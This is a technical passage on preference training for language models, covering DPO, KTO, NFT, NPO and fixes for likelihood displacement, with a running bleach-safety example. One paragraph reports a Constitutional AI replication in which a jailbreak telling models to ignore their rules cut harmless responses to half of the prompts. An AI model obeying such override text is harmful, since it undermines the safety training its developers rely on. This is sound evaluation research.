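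$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-\beta m) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term in the brackets pushes the probability of the chosen answer up, and the second pushes that of the rejected answer down with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ makes the step larger when the policy is further from the recorded preference.

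Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the full warning from −60 to −57 and lowered the refusal's from −20 to −22. The margin is 3 + 2 = 5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.474, and the step is scaled by $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.378.

| Margin $m$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | Scale of the step |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 (before training) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
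| 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The refusal, at −22, is still far more likely than the full warning, at −57. DPO measures changes from the reference model, so its loss on a pair can be low even when the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the scaling, the model's text could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, which is how likelihood displacement arises.

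### What a pair of revisions leaves out

Pairing accepted with rejected revisions adds information that hard filtering discards, but it loses part of what a model would learn from hard filtering. A short calculation for a single prompt shows this loss.

Let $a$ be the share of revisions that the filter accepts. Write $\bar g_A$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$ over accepted revisions, $\bar g_R$ for the average over rejected ones, and $\bar g$ for the average over all of them. The overall average is a mixture of the other two, $\bar g = a \bar g_A + (1-a) \bar g_R$. Subtracting it from $\bar g_A$ and rearranging gives

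$$\bar g_A = \bar g + (1-a)(\bar g_A - \bar g_R)$$

The left-hand side is the direction in which hard filtering moves the model. The first term on the right moves the model toward all revisions, accepted or rejected. The second moves it toward accepted revisions and away from rejected ones. Hard filtering therefore already includes the contrast between the two groups, even though it never trains on a rejected revision.

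The filter accepted one of the three revisions for the bleach question, so $a = 1/3$. Training on the accepted revision, the full warning, is the same as training on the average of all three revisions plus two thirds ($1 - a$) of the difference between the full warning and the average of the other two. At an acceptance rate of 95%, the coefficient on that difference is only 0.05, so hard filtering trains the model almost entirely to imitate the reviser.

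For DPO, every margin is 0 before training, so every pair has a scale of one half. If the chosen answers are accepted revisions and the rejected answers are rejected revisions, the expected first step is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}(\bar g_A - \bar g_R)$$

Whatever the revisions share cancels, so the term $\bar g$ disappears and the pairs no longer teach the model to write like a revision. All three revisions of the bleach answer avoid recommending the mixture. The pairs therefore teach a model that still answers "yes" which safe answers are better, but they don't directly teach it to give a safe answer.

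Pairs with the original response as the rejected answer bring the lesson back. If the policy wrote the originals, their average gradient is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Raising the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model already writes it changes nothing on average, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The expected first step is then $\frac{\beta}{2}\bar g_A$, which points in the same direction as the hard filtering step.

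These results hold for the first step, in expectation, and for one prompt at a time. After the first step, different pairs have different scales. In a small batch, the gradients of the originals do not cancel exactly. Across prompts, hard filtering gives more weight to prompts with more accepted revisions, while pairing weights prompts by their number of pairs. The gradients of the originals also average to zero only if the originals are an unselected sample. A filter that accepts a revision only if it beats its original will keep more of the bad originals, so their average gradient is no longer zero and the pairs train the model against bad originals, which hard filtering does not do.

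A result from Pan and colleagues describes the other end of training. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the filter is somewhat random and accepts revision $y$ with probability $p(y)$. Accepted revisions then have a distribution proportional to the reviser's distribution times $p(y)$, and rejected ones to the reviser's distribution times $1 - p(y)$. The reviser's distribution cancels when we divide the first by the second, so the ratio is proportional to the odds of acceptance, $p(y)/(1-p(y))$. Training to the optimum therefore doesn't teach the lesson missing from the first step either.

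The exponent makes this optimum extreme. At $\beta = 0.1$, it raises the odds to the tenth power, so an answer with an 80% chance of acceptance gains a factor of about a million over one with a 50% chance. Training normally stops long before that point, but it pushes the model in that direction.

Pan and colleagues also compare DPO with ordinary fine-tuning beyond the first step. If the chosen answers stay fixed, the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones, and $\beta$ is small, DPO is approximately fine-tuning on the chosen answers plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They tested this on two sets of prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 12.7% before training. It rose to 18.7% with fine-tuning and 19.0% with DPO on the first set, and to 35.8% and 37.6% respectively on the second. On four other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than one percentage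 point. DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so it may have a small advantage, but most of the improvement came from the chosen answers.

To teach a model both lessons, a developer can fine-tune it on accepted revisions and then train it on accepted-over-rejected pairs, or mix the two kinds of pair.

### Experiments with pairs made from revisions

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025) present CLAIR, a method that pairs a model's answer with a light revision of it. They sampled answers to 32,000 prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model, then made each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The researchers always used the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, and they describe no filter on the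 revisions.

They compared these pairs with three alternatives built from the same prompts. In the first, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo judged which was better. In the second, GPT-4-turbo judged two answers from other models, most of them weaker. In the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer instead of revising Llama's, to test whether the similarity between revision and original mattered. The chosen answer still came from the stronger model, but its average token overlap with the rejected one was 24%, compared with 43% for CLAIR.

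The researchers trained the model on each dataset with five losses for 18 passes and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the largest improvement, in percentage points, over the starting score of 41.45%.

| Chosen over rejected | DPO | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | Best of the five losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over Llama's original (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +0.95 | +7.65 |
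| Better over worse of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +0.65 | +4.65 |
| Better over worse of two answers from other models | +1.10 | −1.95 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer over Llama's answer | −5.00 | +2.45 | +2.45 |

CLAIR had the best result overall, an improvement of 7.65 points that closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. But the result depended on using an anchored loss, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. With plain DPO, CLAIR did much worse than judged pairs of Llama's own answers. Taking the best of 18 tests also makes every method look better. Averaged over all 18, CLAIR improved the score by 2.93 points with the anchored loss and lowered it by 1.68 points with DPO.

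The fresh answers were better than the revisions as text to imitate, but with DPO they made the model much worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between the two answers, including irrelevant ones. In a light revision, most differences are improvements. This is a reason to pair revisions of the same original, which tend to share more text than unrelated answers do. A revision like the refusal, however, may have kept almost nothing. The experiment didn't test pairs of revisions. Its chosen answers also came from a stronger model, so its results may not carry over to a model that revises itself.

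Hugging Face built the same kind of pair in its replication of Constitutional AI, choosing the revision over the original, and did not filter the pairs. It used 21,300 prompts for fine-tuning on revisions and another 21,300 for pairs. On ten prompts that asked for harmful help, the fine-tuned model and the model that also had DPO training both avoided harmful content every time. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a text that tells the model to ignore its rules, each model avoided harmful content on five of the ten prompts. A baseline without the constitutional data avoided it on five prompts without the jailbreak and one with it.

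With ten prompts, the test could have detected only a large benefit from the pairs. A second version, whose revisions mocked harmful requests, did show a difference, avoiding harmful content under the jailbreak seven times after fine-tuning and nine times after DPO. The researchers still recommended the fine-tuned model, because further tests suggested that the DPO model was overtrained and too snarky. The result on average gradients doesn't apply cleanly to this experiment, because the model being trained hadn't written the originals.

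He, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, made preference pairs from models' answers to multiple-choice questions about images. Each model answered a question, was asked to review its answer and look for details it had missed, and then answered again. The researchers checked both answers against an answer key. If only one was right, they used it as the chosen answer and the other as the rejected one, so the original was chosen when the model had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They dropped cases in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

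The filter was essential because the revisions were often worse than the original answers. MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5's score on a set of questions about real-world photographs fell from 61.7% to 48.5% when it reviewed its answers. On a set of science questions, two models turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. If He and colleagues had always chosen the revision, as in the two experiments without a filter, many pairs would have had the worse answer marked as preferred.

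The filter also left only 738 to 4,797 pairs per model from 26,981 questions. The table shows each model's average accuracy, in percent, across the study's eight benchmarks.

| Model | Pairs | Before | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4,797 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 738 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2-7B | 2,361 | 64.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
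| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 1,853 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

DPO beat fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.7 points for all four models, but fine-tuning alone accounted for at least half of each improvement. This is direct evidence that rejected answers can help when the labels are good, though the effect is small. The two kinds of pair were mixed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the worse revisions and how much from the wrong originals. Some faulty revisions also matched the answer key. He et al. found revisions that reached the right option by guessing, such as one that supposed an unseen teapot might be behind a woman in the picture.

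### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Pairing wastes any prompt that lacks one half of the pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, avoid this with a loss that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method takes the change in an answer's log-probability, $\Delta(y)$, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Each answer then has a value:

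$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \sigma(\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U \, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \Delta(y))) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average value, weighting accepted revisions by $\lambda_D$ and rejected ones by $\lambda_U$. An accepted revision gains value as it becomes more likely relative to the reference point $z_0$, and a rejected one as it becomes less likely. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require constant sampling from the policy, so the developer estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

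The group weights compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. In the earlier example, the filter accepted 630 revisions and rejected 370, so by this rule $\lambda_D$ should be between 0.59 and 0.88 when $\lambda_U = 1$.

The choice of ratio within that range affects what the model learns from revisions. Before training, every answer has the same slope, so if the total weights are equal, the expected first step for a prompt with the average acceptance rate is proportional to $\bar g_A - \bar g_R$. Accepted-over-rejected pairs give the same direction, which again does not teach the model to write like a revision. At a ratio of 1.5, the direction is $1.5\,\bar g_A - \bar g_R$, and the extra weight on accepted revisions restores part of that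 lesson.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mainly on preference datasets that they had split into single labelled answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 40.0% when trained with DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% when they kept only one answer per prompt, which left no pairs. With a different model, KTO beat DPO even after they discarded 90% of the desirable answers. This left ten rejected answers for every accepted one, as a very strict filter might.

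KTO also differs from DPO in how it handles answers whose labels contradict the policy. DPO takes its largest steps on pairs that the policy orders wrongly, with a scale close to 1 when $\beta m$ is far below 0. The slope of the KTO value peaks at 0.25 at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. If $\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)$ is −5 for a desirable answer, the slope is 0.007, so KTO barely updates on that answer. This can limit the harm from wrong labels, but it can also prevent KTO from learning difficult examples with correct labels.

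KTO, by contrast, uses the filter's decision to accept or reject each revision. It treats the one-line answer as an undesirable example without comparing it to the full warning. The false rejection therefore gives KTO a wrong label, though it might have done little harm in a preference pair, where the two answers were still in the right order.

### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to learn from rejected answers with ordinary maximum likelihood. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) starts from the same mixture as the identity for hard filtering, applied to probabilities. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $a$, its distribution before the update is

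$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = a\,\pi^+(y \mid x) + (1-a)\,\pi^-(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi^+$ is the distribution of its correct answers and $\pi^-$ that of its incorrect ones. The goal is a policy $\pi_\theta$ that matches $\pi^+$. Since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is known and the developer can estimate $a$ by sampling, any candidate for $\pi^+$ implies a negative policy:

$$\pi_\theta^-(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - a\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-a}$$

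NFT trains $\pi_\theta$ on correct answers as usual and trains the implied negative policy $\pi_\theta^-$ to predict the incorrect ones. There is only one network, so raising the implied probability of a wrong answer means lowering its probability in $\pi_\theta$. Suppose the model is right 25% of the time and writes one particular wrong answer with probability 0.08. The implied negative policy initially assigns that answer the same probability. If training halves the model's probability to 0.04, the implied probability rises to 0.093. If training lowers the model's probability to zero, the implied probability rises to 0.107.

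That is the most it can reach, so the reward for suppressing the answer is limited, unlike with a plain negative weight. With NFT, the push against a wrong answer weakens as that answer becomes rare. In practice, Chen and colleagues apply the formula to each token and cap the penalty on wrong answers that are becoming more likely, because penalising those too strongly made the model worse.

Two models were trained on mathematics questions with exact answers, and new attempts were sampled repeatedly. The baseline was rejection fine-tuning, which repeats hard filtering on new samples. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

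| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO, repeated on new samples | 48.9 | – |
| DAPO (reinforcement learning) | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Rejected answers added 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. Chen and colleagues estimate that correct answers alone supplied about 80% of the best method's improvement at 32 billion parameters. They also prove that NFT has the same gradient as GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, if the prompts are given the right weights and the answers come from the current policy.

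When the policy writes all the answers itself, the average gradient $\bar g$ is zero, so by the earlier identity $\bar g_A$ and $\bar g_A - \bar g_R$ have the same direction. Hard filtering and NFT therefore have the same expected first step on each prompt, apart from its size. Any benefit from the rejected answers must come from less noisy estimates, different weights on prompts or later steps. Chen and colleagues observed that during training the model's answers became less varied with rejection fine-tuning and more varied with NFT.

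NFT is less suited to rejected revisions. Its formula needs the probability that the sampling process produces each answer given only the prompt. For a revision, that means summing over every original response and critique that could have led to it, which is impractical. If the policy's own probability were used instead, the mixture would no longer hold, because the revisions were not sampled from the policy given only the prompt. NFT is therefore better suited to rejected original responses, or to new attempts sampled from the prompt alone after the model has trained on revisions.

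## What happens when rejected text is made less likely

Any method that trains against a rejected revision makes that revision less likely, and the probability it loses shifts to other text, which may be worse.

### Where the probability goes

A language model first gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

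$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a sampled token $y$ changes the logits by

$$z_v \leftarrow z_v + \begin{cases} -\eta\,(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ +\eta\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

A gradient step that makes token $y$ less likely lowers its logit $z_y$ and raises the other logits, with larger increases for more likely tokens. Lowering $z_y$ alone would spread the lost probability over the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The unequal increases give the most likely alternative more than that proportional share.

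A policy that hasn't yet learned to warn about mixing bleach and vinegar can open its answer with "Yes" (the dangerous advice), "Sorry" (the refusal), "No" (the one-line answer) or "Mixing" (the full warning). The filter has correctly rejected the refusal, so training makes "Sorry" less likely. The steps in the table have size 1, far larger than in real training.

| First token | Before | Proportional sharing | After one step | After two steps |
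|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| "No" | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| "Mixing" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The dangerous opening gains more probability than the refusal loses. After two steps, both good openings are less likely than before, although no example penalised them. A negative example marks text to avoid but doesn't specify a replacement, so the replacement depends on what the model already tends to write.

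This can work very well when those habits are good. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, only against its own wrong answers. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, while training only on correct answers raised it to 74.1%. The model already solved most of these problems, so much of the probability taken from wrong solutions could go to right ones. The policy in the table has the opposite habit.

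### A penalty with no floor

A plain penalty on log-probability has no minimum, and its gradient on the token's logit doesn't shrink as the token becomes less likely. As $\pi_y$ approaches 0, the factor $1-\pi_y$ approaches 1, so each further step lowers the logit by almost the full $\eta$, even though the model has practically stopped writing the token. The parameters that produce that logit also produce the rest of the model's text, so these updates damage that text too.

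Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Negative Preference Optimization*, when they studied unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data. They took a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, and applied the plain penalty to the pairs about some of them. In the test with 5% of the authors, forgetting improved briefly, then the model's general performance dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

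Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the chosen answer. With $\Delta(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, the loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \Delta(y)), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = 2\sigma(\beta \Delta(y))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

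The weight $2\sigma(\beta\Delta(y))$ is 1 before training, which matches the plain penalty, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. DPO's weight shrinks at the same rate if the chosen answer's probability doesn't change. At common settings, however, the weight shrinks slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 22,000 times less likely ($\Delta = -10$) still gets a weight of 0.54. At $\Delta = -50$, the weight is 0.013.

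The NPO loss reaches its lower bound of 0 only when the answer's probability is exactly zero, so the model keeps drifting. For a simple logistic regression model with nearly unrelated examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the drift grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO and in proportion to the number of steps under the plain penalty.

In the test that required forgetting 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's abilities. When asked about the forgotten authors, this model wrote fluent sentences with wrong details. That counts as success in unlearning, because a model that had never read about the authors would also guess. But a wrong guess about bleach could injure someone, so a developer who suppresses a bad revision also has to teach the model a good answer.

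### Likelihood displacement

Although every DPO pair includes a good answer, training can make that answer less likely too, because the loss falls whenever the rejected answer loses more log-probability than the chosen one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability while the loss improves. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to equally good text and catastrophic if it moves to much worse text.

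They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point in training. Probability shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

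The cause lies in how the model computes logits. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and keeps another list $W_v$ for each token. The logit is their inner product $\langle W_v, h \rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. A DPO step on two single tokens moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so if the token vectors stay fixed, the logit of any token $v$ changes in proportion to

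$$\langle W_v,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

In an invented example, each word is a vector of two numbers, and the first number measures how strongly the word denies something. Training prefers "No" over "Never", so the direction is $(1,1) - (2,1) = (-1, 0)$.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
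| "Never" (rejected) | (2, 1) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "Yes" | (−1, 1) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Training the model to prefer "No" to the rejected answer "Never" improved the loss, because "No" went from 8 times as likely as "Never" to 22 times as likely. But the two words differed only in that "Never" denies more strongly, so training moved the model towards weaker denial, and the probability of "Yes" rose the most.

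The same thing happened with full answers in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues tried to make two open chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same kind, they used a reward model to pick the better one. The models already refused fairly often, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the models refused less often, even though no pair favored complying over refusing. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

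Most DPO training doesn't end like this, and models often improve while their chosen answers become less likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but that of the token that fell most in an answer had typically dropped by about 10. A few such tokens can account for much of the fall in an answer's probability while the model still writes similar text. A fall in the probability of chosen answers is therefore a warning sign that developers should follow up by reading samples from the model.

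### Why pairs of revisions are at risk

Accepted and rejected revisions of the same response often share most of their words. If they share an opening, the chosen and rejected terms in the DPO gradient are identical there and cancel. DPO first pushes probabilities apart at the token where the two texts diverge, much as in the one-token experiment. After that token, the same words may follow in slightly different contexts, so the upward and downward pushes on them nearly cancel and training does little to make those words more likely in the chosen revision.

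This makes shared wording a plausible cause of displacement, but it turned out to be a poor predictor. Razin and colleagues compared edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, with a score based on hidden states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

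$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

In one experiment, models were trained on sets of 512 pairs, and the sets differed in how similar the chosen and rejected answers were. The higher a set's CHES score, the more the log-probability of its chosen answers fell, but in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. There was no such pattern for edit distance.

The risk therefore depends on how similarly the model represents the two answers. On the unsafe requests, pairs of two refusals tended to have higher scores than pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. By analogy, pairing the full warning about chlorine gas with the long, repetitive one is riskier than pairing it with the refusal to discuss cleaning products. The riskier pair is also less useful because both of its answers are good.

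A developer can compute CHES in one pass of the model over the data, then drop the riskiest pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. With this filter, a developer who used pairs to avoid discarding rejected revisions would still discard at least 85% of the pairs.

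In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that DPO did worse as the gap between the two answers' quality scores narrowed. They therefore used DPO only for pairs with a clear gap, then fine-tuned on the chosen answers from the close pairs instead of discarding those pairs entirely. This beat DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks with language model judges. For close pairs, the method amounts to hard filtering, because it deletes the rejected answer. Avoiding displacement may not be the only reason the method helps, since judges also make more mistakes on close pairs.

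### Losses that protect the chosen answer

A developer can also keep all the pairs and change the loss. The simplest repair adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This teaches the model to write like an accepted revision, which training on pairs of revisions alone does not. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it also kept refusal rates from falling, although dropping risky pairs raised them further.

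Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. If $m$ is the DPO margin, the chosen answer's gradient has weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$ and the rejected answer's has weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, these are 1.05 and 0.05 before training. When the margin reaches 50, the rejected answer's weight has shrunk to 0.0007, so the method has become fine-tuning on accepted revisions. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a case with two answers, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less leaves DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, while an $\alpha$ of 10 pulls the model far from the reference. Averaging the added term over tokens instead of summing it divides its weight by the length of the answer, so the same $\alpha$ can have very different effects in a program that averages and one that sums.

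DPO-Positive penalises the loss only when the chosen answer falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

If the chosen revision has lost 3 units of log-probability and the rejected one 8, the margin is 5 and DPO's loss is 0.474, down from 0.693 before training. With $\lambda = 5$, DPO-Positive subtracts 15 from the margin, which raises the loss to 1.313. The penalty disappears once the chosen revision returns to its starting probability, so it counters a fall below that level, but only DPO's own loss pushes the probability higher. Cho and colleagues point out that a low enough probability for the rejected answer can still outweigh the penalty. In their small example with four possible answers per prompt, DPO-Positive hardly raised the chosen answer's probability for one prompt, and some answers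 outside the pairs became more likely instead.

Their own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can improve the loss. The loss replaces that answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. With an equal mixture, driving the rejected answer's probability to zero only halves the mixed value, which adds at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the margin. Any further improvement must come from making the chosen answer more likely. For a single pair, the method guarantees that the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability, provided the loss never rises during training.

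Cho and colleagues compared the four losses on two Qwen2.5 models, using GSM8K and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows checkable instructions.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with added likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

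Bounded DPO was best in all three columns, but by less than one point each time, and each configuration had only one run. The other two repairs each did worse than plain DPO in one column.

All of these losses assume that the chosen answer should become more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues question this assumption. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, making an answer worth 8 more likely will degrade it, even if the rejected answer was worth only 6. They therefore designed two anchored losses:

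$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta(y_w)) + \sigma(\beta\Delta(y_l))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta\Delta(y_w)) - \sigma(\beta m)$$

APO-zero, which fits chosen answers that are better than the model's usual ones, raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each term in its loss has a limited range, so driving both answers towards zero probability returns the loss to its starting value of 0. In DPO, the same movement can reduce the loss as long as the margin between the two answers grows. When the chosen answers are worse than the model's usual ones, APO-down fits instead. It lowers the probability of both answers, and lowers the rejected one further.

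The table breaks down the earlier MixEval-Hard results by anchored loss and adds a second edition of the test. It again shows the largest improvement in percentage points. GPT-4-turbo wrote the light revisions, while models weaker than the model being trained wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in the other dataset.

| Pairs and test edition | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light revisions, June 2024 | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
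| Light revisions, August 2024 | +5.05 | +5.95 | −1.20 |
| Mostly weaker models, June 2024 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Mostly weaker models, August 2024 | +4.30 | +4.65 | +4.80 |

In every row, the better of the two anchored losses is the one D'Oosterlinck and colleagues would predict. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since APO-zero led DPO on light revisions by 7.1 points on one edition and 0.9 on the other.

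APO-zero should usually suit accepted revisions, because they are meant to improve on the model's first answers. A developer with a strong policy and an older or smaller reviser may need APO-down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that future systems could score each pair with a reward model to choose which loss to use. A filter that scores both the revision and the original response already provides much of the information needed for that choice.

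Im and colleagues address the missing probability more directly by penalizing any change in the pair's total probability, adjusted for length, so that the chosen answer has to gain roughly what the rejected one loses. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this improved AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms, and general benchmark scores by more than 9%. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. It derives a condition that any displacement-resistant penalty must meet, though meeting it may not be enough. A new loss based on this condition reduced displacement in tests.

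### One false sentence in ten

The filter accepts or rejects a whole revision, but the fault may be in a single sentence. A longer revision of the bleach answer might have ten sentences of 20 tokens each. Nine correctly explain the chlorine gas, its effect on the lungs and safer ways to clean, but the sixth reads, "Opening a window makes the mixture safe." The filter rightly rejects the revision, and a negative update then lowers the log-probability of all 200 tokens, 180 of which belong to correct sentences. This credit problem arises because the training signal doesn't identify the text that caused the rejection.

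The softmax corrects a little of this. A negative step lowers a token's logit by $\eta(1-\pi_y)$, so the logits of tokens that the model predicts confidently fall less. If the word that makes the sentence false has a probability of 0.05 and every other token has 0.8, the false word's logit falls by $0.95\eta$ and each of the others by $0.2\eta$. The nine sound sentences still account for 88% of the total reduction.

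With many revisions, some of the error averages out. If a sentence about chlorine gas appears in eight accepted revisions and two rejected ones, all weighted equally, the net effect is to make it more likely. The false claim about the window should appear mostly in rejected revisions and so become less likely. Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer relies on this averaging, but it helps little when a developer has only three revisions per prompt.

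Pairing the rejected revision with a corrected copy assigns credit much more precisely. The first five sentences cancel exactly, and most of the remaining update applies to the false claim. This is why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues revised answers lightly. However, the model may represent the two texts so similarly that displacement becomes more likely, so a developer using pairs this close should also use a loss that keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely.

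A mask makes the choice of tokens explicit. It gives each token its own weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

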